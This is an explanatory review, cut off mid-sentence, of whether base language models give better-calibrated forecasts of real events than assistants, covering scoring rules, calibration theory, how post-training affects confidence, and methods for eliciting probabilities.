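# Are Base Models Better Probabilistic Forecasters of Real Events than Assistants?

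## Base models, assistants and how a probability forecast is scored

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. People increasingly use such models to forecast real events. They ask how likely it is that a ceasefire will happen, a candidate will win an election or inflation will rise, and score the answer once the outcome is known. Almost all the models they use are assistants, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and chat. The base model is the model before that further training, when it had only learned to predict text. Many people expect base models to give more trustworthy probabilities, because researchers have seen the further training damage calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Few experiments test that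 expectation on real events, and interpreting them requires care about what counts as a base model and what counts as a better forecast.

### From text prediction to assistant

A base model is trained on an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this trillions of times. This procedure doesn't teach the model that a question calls for an answer, so a base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. To get a forecast, a researcher has to write a text whose natural continuation is the forecast, then read off the probability of "yes" or the number that follows. The method of getting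 a probability out of a model is usually called elicitation.

Most developers publish little about what happens next. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one training process from start to finish. Post-training begins after three stages that produce the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a shorter stage on long documents.

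Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good responses. Next is preference training, which shifts probability toward the better of two responses to the same request. An older variant first fits a second model to human judgements and uses its output as a reward. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Unlike instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate text, preference training and reinforcement learning reward whole answers and don't require a word's probability to match how often it appears in any body of writing.

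A reasoning model is trained in much the same stages, but on different material. The examples for Olmo 3 Think contain long written deliberations, and the model learns to produce one before its final answer. Developers can also skip stages. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without instruction tuning. R1-Zero's outputs included checks of their own work but were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek restored instruction tuning for R1. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on text from R1, using about 800,000 samples for the Qwen models. Forecasting researchers often use these "distilled" models because they are small and free to download.

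The cleanest way to learn how post-training affects forecasts is to test a base model and the post-trained model made from it on the same items. This isn't always possible, because some developers release only the post-trained model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, the closest competitor to their own reasoning model, has no public base version. Even when a base version is public, it may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so findings about base models from 2020 may not apply to their base model.

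### What forecasting papers call "base"

The term "base model" can be misleading, because many forecasting papers use it for whatever model their training started from, which is often already an assistant or a reasoning model. "Starting checkpoint" is a safer term for that model.

It is easy to call a model "base" when it has already been fine-tuned. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. In one paragraph, they name the real base model, Qwen 2.5-14B, explain that DeepSeek's reasoning data turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and then adopt that reasoning model "as the base model" for all later comparisons. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compare reasoning models with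 "base" counterparts that are instruction-tuned, according to a footnote. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, write that the best forecasting systems so far have mostly relied on "base models", but one of their examples is *ForecastBench* by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), which tested only instruction-following chat models. Even *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which retraces the Olmo 3 pipeline, counts a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples as part of the "shared base".

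*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "Base" for GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, before it was trained on forecasting. That row comes last in the results table on all four measures of forecast quality, so a hurried reader could mistake it for strong evidence against base models. The table helps assess whether training on forecasting improves a reasoning model, but it provides no evidence about base models.

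### Knowledge cutoffs

A forecasting test needs events that the model's training text doesn't cover. The date that text ends is called the knowledge cutoff, and developers publish it for many models. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists the cutoffs of eight current systems, which range from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Published cutoff dates are less precise than they look. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all on financial facts that became public that month, and looked for the month in which a model's accuracy settles at its lower level. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy didn't reach the lower level until June. For GPT-6 Astra, the official cutoff is 30 April and the measured one is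 also June. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data, so whether an event in April 2025 falls after the cutoff depends on which date a researcher uses.

Matched pairs are also hard to compare fairly because post-training uses newer data than pretraining, sometimes much newer. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026. On a question that resolved in January 2026, the finished version of such a model may have been trained on the answer, so a better score than the base version's would not be evidence that it forecasts better.

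### What a forecasting question looks like

The 2026 paper by Turtel and colleagues gives a complete example of a forecasting question. It asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026, with a prediction date of 3 December 2025. For the answer to be yes, authorised representatives of both governments must sign a written agreement by 28 February, and official sources or major news outlets must confirm it. Informal understandings and one-sided pauses do not count. The example also includes summaries of news articles, none dated later than 2 December. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a number between 0 and 1. After the deadline, a separate system that never sees the forecast resolves the question as yes (1) or no (0).

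ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as one asking whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. It generates others by applying a template to a public dataset, such as one asking whether the average temperature at the Abbeville weather station in France will be higher on a given later date than today. Each dataset question asks for eight forecasts, at horizons from a week to ten years, which are scored against the station's records in the Abbeville example. A market question can stay open for a decade, so until it resolves, Karger and colleagues score the forecast against the previous day's crowd estimate. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it measures agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy about the event.

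Both kinds of question can be used for live forecasting, in which the model answers before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues regard this as the gold standard, but scores may take months or years to arrive. Most research therefore relies on backtesting, which uses questions that have already resolved, but only after the model's knowledge cutoff. The ceasefire question is a backtest because GPT-OSS has a stated cutoff of June 2024 and the events in the dataset run from July 2024 to January 2026. Backtests can be scored the same day, but later information may leak into the test. The questions also stop testing forecasting once newer models have knowledge cutoffs later than the events.

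### Scoring a single forecast

Counting correct calls will not do. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction while expressing very different confidence. The standard remedy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

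Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

The square does useful work. Suppose the forecaster really believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. The score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when $p = q$. Reporting anything else costs the square of the distance, so a forecaster who believes 80 percent and reports 60 pays 0.04 on average for the caution. A score with this property is strictly proper: honesty is the best strategy under it.

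The log score is strictly proper too:

$$\text{LS} = o\log p + (1-o)\log(1-p)$$

The log score is never above zero, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives every event 50 percent scores −0.69. The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. If a forecaster gives an event 1 percent and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and the log score is −4.6. If the forecast was zero, the log score is minus infinity, which is why Turtel and colleagues clip all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing it. Pretraining also uses the log score, applied to the next token rather than to an event, and this is a large part of the case for expecting base models to be calibrated.

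### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should happen. Calibration indicates how many events will occur "without telling you which ones" (Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*).

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Sort the forecasts into bins, often ten, and in each bin take the gap between the average forecast $\bar p_b$ and the share of events that happened $\bar o_b$. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in it:

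$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar o_b - \bar p_b\right|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but a forecaster can easily reach it without knowing anything, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. Suppose a conclave elects one of a hundred cardinals as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and half a percent to each of the other 95. One in five front-runners wins, against a forecast of one in ten, and none of the others does, so the informed forecaster has a calibration error of about 0.01. Yet the informed forecaster has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

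The ignorant forecast lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities never leave the base rate, the share of comparable questions that resolve yes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argued that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated, and forecasting research still follows this principle. Sharpness alone is worth nothing, since anyone can say 0 or 100 percent. It helps only when the forecasts also show discrimination, moving up for events that happen and down for events that do not.

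Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the Brier score combines these properties. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses his decomposition in this form:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b-\bar o_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar o_b-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

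where $\bar o$ is the base rate over all the questions. The equation is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal and approximate otherwise. Reliability, despite its name, measures error: it is calibration error again with squares in place of absolute gaps, and smaller is better. Murphy's own word for the middle term was "resolution", an awkward choice in a field where questions also resolve, and "discrimination" avoids the clash. It grows as the bins differ more in how often their events happened. Uncertainty depends on the questions alone, and no forecaster can do anything about it.

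Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score means little without the base rate of the questions. Forecasting the base rate every time scores 0.25 if half the questions resolve yes, but 0.0475 if one in twenty does. Li and colleagues report scores between 0.183 and 0.192 for four Claude models on prediction-market questions. Forecasting the base rate on those questions would have scored about 0.216, so the models' advantage over that strategy is smaller than a comparison with 0.25 would suggest.

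Many papers use another measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

### Ten questions, four forecasters

If three of ten questions resolve yes, the uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. In the last two rows of the table, the five questions with high forecasts include all three that resolve yes.

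| Forecasts | Calibration error | Reliability | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 30% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 60% on five, 0% on five | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.34 |
| 90% on five, 0% on five | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.165 | −0.49 |

A forecaster who says 30 percent on every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.04 better than one who says 50 percent, but does not separate one question from another. A forecaster who says 60 percent on five questions and 0 on the rest is also calibrated, since three of the five happen and none of the others do, and is much sharper. Three misses of 0.4 and two of 0.6, squared and averaged over the ten questions, give this forecaster a score of 0.12.

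The 90 percent forecaster picks out the same five questions but is overconfident about them. This forecaster has a much worse calibration error than the one who says 30 percent throughout, but a better Brier score and log score. The overconfidence is also fairly easy to correct. Given enough past outcomes, one could learn that this forecaster's 90 percent means 60 and recalibrate, which would lower the Brier score to 0.12. Recalibration can't improve the constant 30 percent forecast, which gives every question the same probability. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistics can always correct reliability after the fact but cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lack.

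The table's five forecasts of zero are risky. If one of those events had happened, the Brier score would have risen by 0.1 and the log score would have fallen to minus infinity. With only ten questions, luck can easily decide the ranking, so real comparisons need hundreds.

### Three meanings of "better forecaster"

The claim that base models forecast better than assistants could mean that they are better calibrated, that they discriminate better, or that their total error is lower. Even near-identical models can rank differently on these measures. Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one starting checkpoint on the same questions and varied only the scoring rule used as the reward. The copy trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier score (0.1648) and the best AUC (0.751), but the copy trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error (0.043 against 0.057). These gaps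 are small and come from one training run per copy.

Base models are popularly expected to be better calibrated than assistants, because researchers have seen post-training damage calibration. Even if this is entirely right, assistants could still have lower total error if post-training made them overconfident but also better at distinguishing events that happen from those that do not. A base model would then resemble the forecaster who says 30 percent for every question, and an assistant would resemble the one who says 90 percent on the right five questions.

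## Why training on text could give calibrated forecasts, and what later training does to them

Because the log score is strictly proper, pretraining pushes a base model toward calibrated probabilities about text. This does not establish that the model's probabilities about events are calibrated, which is what forecasting requires.

### From the log score to calibration

For each token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Training lowers the total penalty, or loss:

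$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose that sentences beginning "Tomorrow we expect" continue with "rain" 70 percent of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of $p$ pays $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$ on average, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. More generally, if token $k$ comes next with true frequency $q_k$, the average penalty is

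$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k\log q_k}_{\text{unpredictability of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{cost of wrong probabilities}}$$

No model can reduce the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text. The part that comes from wrong probabilities is never negative, and it is zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every token. A model with the lowest possible loss is therefore calibrated about text, so tokens to which it gives a 70 percent probability appear 70 percent of the time.

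Real models never get that far. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may still be calibrated, because calibration requires much less than perfection. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on some group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent whenever it is 70 percent would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question, without any new knowledge about the questions. Pretraining long enough to produce a competent model should have found such an easy correction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. They assume that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, and have only partial theoretical support for that assumption.

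The same reasoning explains why image classifiers, which are also trained on a log score, are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training to gain accuracy even while the loss on new images rises, whereas developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises.

Calibration is more complicated when answers can be longer than one token. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and to be calibrated about the answer it needs the right total probability across all these wordings. To lower its confidence in Paris, the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first word, so it must be able to predict which answer it will give before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues show that if the model can do this, the correction takes only a little extra computation at each token. Their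 theory therefore predicts calibration for answers that a model can give immediately, but makes no such prediction for answers that require lengthy reasoning.

### From text to events

Given a forecasting question, a base model that predicts text perfectly assigns "Yes" the probability that a document beginning with that question continues with "Yes". Whether this is also the probability of the event depends on who writes such documents and when. The writer of an archive of resolved questions knows the outcomes, so the share of "Yes" answers is the share of events that happened, whereas the share in a column of predictions measures only opinion because the writer is guessing.

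In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the blogger dynomight asked the assistant version of GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold and found it overconfident. Events that it put at 20 percent happened 35 to 40 percent of the time. In November 2023, a commenter, Tao Lin, replied that chat models' predictions are poorly calibrated, whereas base models are in some cases perfectly calibrated. In response, dynomight suggested that training on the log score produces calibrated token probabilities, which in turn produce calibrated percentages, and that post-training then ruins this calibration.

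Another commenter, Sune, objected that calibrated token predictions do not give calibrated percentages. Sune wrote that expecting calibration would make sense if one began a story describing the situation, had the model continue it many times, and counted the continuations in which the event happens. If 30 of 100 continuations end in a ceasefire, the forecast is 30 percent. This forecast should be calibrated if the story's details are representative and the training data has no bias in how such stories end. But people usually ask the model for a number, and then the log score rewards predicting the number a writer would put there. The commenter justinpombrio added that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10 percent, a base model should too, and if people are badly calibrated, it should copy that as well.

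The objection seems right, and dynomight was "100% convinced" by it. If writers put "90 percent" on events that happen 70 percent of the time, a base model that predicts these writers perfectly has the best possible loss on the digits, but its forecasts are 20 points too high.

Researchers can also measure the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token, which amounts to Sune's method with one-word continuations. This has the strengths of the story method if the prompt looks like a record written after the event, but the same problem as asking for a number if the prompt looks like somebody's prediction. Sune's proviso about endings is serious in either case. People write a great deal about a coup that takes place and hardly anything about one that nobody attempted, so a base model could predict text well and still give too much probability to dramatic outcomes.

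The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also may not cover questions about the future, because it applies to data like the training data. Strictly, it requires that the model have no easy way to lower its loss on each set of test questions separately. They consider this plausible when the questions resemble a reasonably sized part of the pretraining text, as trivia questions do. Questions about next year resemble older forecasting questions, but pretraining never penalised a wrong answer about next year. On the older questions, a model could often lower its loss by memorising outcomes reported elsewhere in its training text, which would encourage more confidence than real forecasting warrants. Calibration may still carry over to the future, but the log score does not guarantee it.

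TruthfulQA is a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory, because the text that the models learned from is often wrong on these questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model was only slightly more accurate on TruthfulQA than the older GPT-3.5, but post-training improved its accuracy greatly. So on questions where many writers are mistaken, post-training moved the model away from what people commonly write and toward what is true. The same shift could help a forecaster when popular expectations about an event are wrong.

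*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, when the prompt listed the possible answers by letter. The paper also shows that calibration on one kind of question can fail to transfer to another. A model with 52 billion parameters, trained to predict whether it would answer a trivia question correctly, was very well calibrated on new trivia. On a task of completing passages from stories, the same predictor gave consistently low probabilities, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than predicting 50 percent every time. Training it on the story task and two others as well as trivia lowered the score to 0.108. This predictor was an addition to the base model, with its own training, so its failure doesn't show that a base model's ordinary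 token probabilities would fail in the same way.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from exam questions, trivia and mathematics, where researchers can check the answers immediately. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on varied multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options (A), (B) and so on, and took the model's probabilities for the letters as its confidence. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

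The results depended heavily on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and worsened calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except near 0 and 100 percent, where it was overconfident. A yes-or-no forecast resembles the true-or-false task, and forecasts of rare events most need to be accurate near those extremes.

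The best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version is in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI used a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D with how often that letter was correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The two versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of human exams, so post-training made calibration much worse without noticeably reducing the model's knowledge.

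The GPT-4 plots cover one model, one method of elicitation and questions whose answers were known when people wrote the training text, so they don't settle the matter for forecasting. People often cite them as though they did. When dynomight asked for a source for the claim about base models, other commenters linked to these plots. The damage is also smaller than a tenfold increase suggests. An average gap of 0.074 adds at least 0.005 to a Brier score, and more if the gaps are uneven, so a modest gain in discrimination could outweigh it.

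Developers have not kept published calibration results up to date. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

Nakkiran and colleagues provide much broader evidence than the GPT-4 report. They tested base and post-trained models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt, sampled 50 responses, and grouped the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched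 the correct answer. They call agreement between confidence and accuracy "semantic calibration".

In more than 650 such evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that bigger models were better calibrated on letter probabilities. A tiny model can be calibrated mainly by spreading its responses over many wrong answers.

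Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Mistral 7B allowed a comparison between stages of post-training because researchers had released three versions: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a model trained with instruction tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated. The base and instruction-tuned versions, both trained only on the log score, were better calibrated.

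Written reasoning also harmed calibration, even in base models. Base models that reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics problems were underconfident. The method measures confidence as the share of responses that give the most common answer, so it records 60 percent when 30 of the 50 responses agree, but in these tests the most common answer was almost always right. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject did not cause the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones.

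In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. The models tended to be well calibrated only where the add-ons predicted this distribution successfully. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least on grade-school mathematics.

This implies that if a base model reasons at length before forecasting, it may lose the calibration that was the reason for using it. The reasoning can still be worthwhile if it improves discrimination enough.

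### How post-training does the damage

Preference training changes what a token probability means. Suppose a base model gives answer A 80 percent and answer B 20 percent, and these are the correct chances of each being right. Saying A 80 percent of the time is ideal for imitating text, but saying A every time earns the most reward. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of the token "A" toward 100 percent, although A is still right only 80 percent of the time. The model needn't have lost any information, because the token probability now measures how likely the model is to say A, not how likely A is to be right.

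Preference methods usually penalise drift from the starting checkpoint, so the model doesn't go all the way. Write $\beta$ for the strength of that penalty, $q$ for the starting probability of A, and suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With $q$ also the chance that A is right, the best policy has the odds

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} \;=\; \frac{q}{1-q}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2q-1}{\beta}\right)$$

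With $q = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the odds rise from 4 to about 80, so a well-founded forecast of 80 percent becomes almost 99 percent. At $q = 0.5$ nothing changes. This kind of training pushes probabilities away from 50 percent but keeps their order, so recalibration can undo much of the distortion.

Kadavath and colleagues found just that in a brief experiment with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human preferences. The probabilities it gave to answer letters looked very badly calibrated. They then raised the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to total 1. With $T = 2.5$, a probability of 97 percent against 3 becomes 80 against 20. This temperature largely repaired calibration on three tests. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a single adjustment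 can't fix, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

Preference training also makes a model's wording less varied, which may be a separate effect from the overconfidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not investigated how variety of wording relates to calibration or to the confidence that models express in words.

Rewarding answers only for being right or wrong favours confident guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so a model trained or selected on such scores should always guess. These rewards also treat an answer given with "I'm 60 percent sure" the same as that answer given with certainty. Applying a proper scoring rule to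 the stated probability would distinguish the two, and some researchers now train forecasting models this way.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) distinguishes between training methods in the same way as Nakkiran and colleagues. Its theoretical analysis finds that supervised fine-tuning gives well-calibrated confidence because it uses the log score, while reinforcement learning and DPO induce overconfidence because the model exploits the reward. The paper proposes correcting this by fine-tuning the model again after reinforcement learning, on text it has produced itself.

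Instruction tuning may do more harm than this suggests. *BaseCal* (2026) attributes overconfidence to both instruction tuning and learning from human feedback, while a 2023 study found that instruction tuning harmed calibration and human feedback helped to maintain it. The log-score argument is consistent with such harm, because instruction tuning makes a model calibrated about the example responses, which people or models write to be correct and helpful. If those responses state facts that the model never learned, the log score trains it to answer firmly whether or not it has the knowledge. The amount of harm probably depends on the examples, so it is unsafe to generalise from the Mistral comparison.

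The chat format also adds overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. In an ordinary conversation, a user who asks "how sure are you?" is asking about the model's own output, so the overconfidence is greater. The paper's remedy is applied while the model is in use and needs no retraining.

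Forecasts from reasoning models are also harder to measure. Once a model has written several paragraphs arguing for "Yes", the next-token probability of "Yes" will be close to 1. That probability reflects how well the final word fits the argument and gives very little information about the event. Getting a usable probability requires sampling many separate lines of reasoning or asking the model for a number.

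Some evidence suggests that the confidence signal survives post-training inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a base model's internal activity that corresponds to confidence. Shifting the instruction-tuned version's activity along this direction changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested, though more strongly in some than in others. The paper suggests that overconfidence may come from a failure to express the signal faithfully. This is suggestive at best, because being able to raise and lower stated confidence is weaker evidence than finding that the signal tracks the truth.

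*BaseCal* uses signals from the base model to recover calibrated confidence from the assistant's internal activity, and needs no labelled answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the damage to calibration as universal across models and preference methods, and fine-tune the assistant again with calibration error as part of the loss. If repairs like these worked on forecasting questions, the choice between a base model and an assistant would matter much less, because a forecaster could have the assistant's skill with something close to the base model's calibration.

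### Asking for the probability in words

Someone using an assistant could ask how confident it is instead of using its token probabilities. Researchers who tried this in 2023 with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude found that the stated confidences were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities on three sets of factual and science questions, often with half the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are more cautious. They say that stated confidence is sometimes better for instruction-tuned models, and that a model may be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on the other.

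This is a good reply to the claim that the GPT-4 plots prove assistants can't give useful probabilities. But it compares two ways of questioning an assistant, and a method that halves a large error can still leave a large one. It therefore doesn't show that an assistant's stated confidence is as well calibrated as the base model's token probabilities.

Models' stated confidence has been poorly calibrated on harder questions. The data company Scale asked four OpenAI reasoning models, from o1 to o3, to rate their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Their calibration errors ranged from 34 percent for o3 to 83 percent for o1. When Scale replaced each model's ratings with random numbers from 0 to 100, the errors were 36 and 45 percent. So o3 did not do significantly better than random ratings, and the other three models did much worse.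 These are old models on a deliberately extreme exam, and people do not choose forecasting questions for their difficulty in the same way. Still, overconfidence on questions a model can't answer is a concern for its use in forecasting.

Easier tests show how a falling calibration error can conceal rising confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports results for Llama 3 8B after instruction tuning and again after reinforcement learning from human preferences. Neither version is a base model. In five of the six comparisons between them, calibration error went *down* after reinforcement learning. Accuracy went up in the same five, however, and that could account for the improvement. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives the last column of this table:

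| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, direct answer | 12% → 11% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 98% → 99% |
| Grade-school mathematics, with reasoning | 55% → 74% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
| Science questions, direct answer | 87% → 91% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 97% → 98% |
| Common-sense questions, direct answer | 72% → 76% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 93% → 94% |

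Implied confidence rose slightly in every row of the table and in the two comparisons not shown there. Calibration improved only because a model that was nearly always certain became right more often. Its stated confidence also poorly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.68, and recalibration can do little to fix that.

The same work traces part of the problem to the reward model, which scores responses during preference training and tends to give confident wording higher scores regardless of the answer's quality. Correcting for this bias during training cut the calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.173 to 0.046 and barely changed accuracy. The overconfidence therefore comes partly from training choices that developers can change.

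A forecast differs somewhat from confidence in one's own answer. A model can give the probability of a ceasefire without first committing to "yes" or "no", so the overconfidence that comes from defending an earlier response may matter less. Sune's objection still applies, though. An assistant that writes "30 percent" has learned from text in which people write such numbers, and then from rewards that seldom depend on whether the event happened. The log-score argument gives no direct reason to trust a written percentage from either kind of model. It favours the base model only in the probabilities it assigns to short answers, on questions that closely resemble its training text.

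## Trials of base models on questions that have since resolved

Whether a trial uses a base model's strengths depends on how the researchers get a probability from the model. They can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, put solved examples before the question, have the model write a number, or have it write many news reports set after the deadline and count the outcomes. Very few researchers have tried any of these methods on real events with a true base model, and the most direct comparison with assistants has serious flaws.

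### Comparing "Yes" with "No"

The forecaster Nuño Sempere described the simplest method in *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3* (2023). The prompt is the question followed by "[Yes/No]". The researcher adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" as the next token, does the same for "No" and "no", and computes

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Dividing by the total is necessary because a base model also assigns probability to tokens that are not answers, such as a line break or the first word of another question.

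The result can depend heavily on wording. The invented figures below illustrate how a base model might respond to three versions of a question about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine.

| Prompt | "Yes" | "No" | Other tokens | Implied chance of a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two sides sign a ceasefire before 1 March? [Yes/No] | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Will 1 March arrive without a signed ceasefire? [Yes/No] | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 45% |
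| The first wording, after four solved questions, three of them answered "No" | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 20% |

The first two prompts ask the same thing, so the forecasts should agree. They don't, because this model leans toward "No" whatever the question. If the lean multiplies the odds of "Yes" by the same factor in both wordings, it cancels out in the geometric mean of the two odds for a ceasefire:

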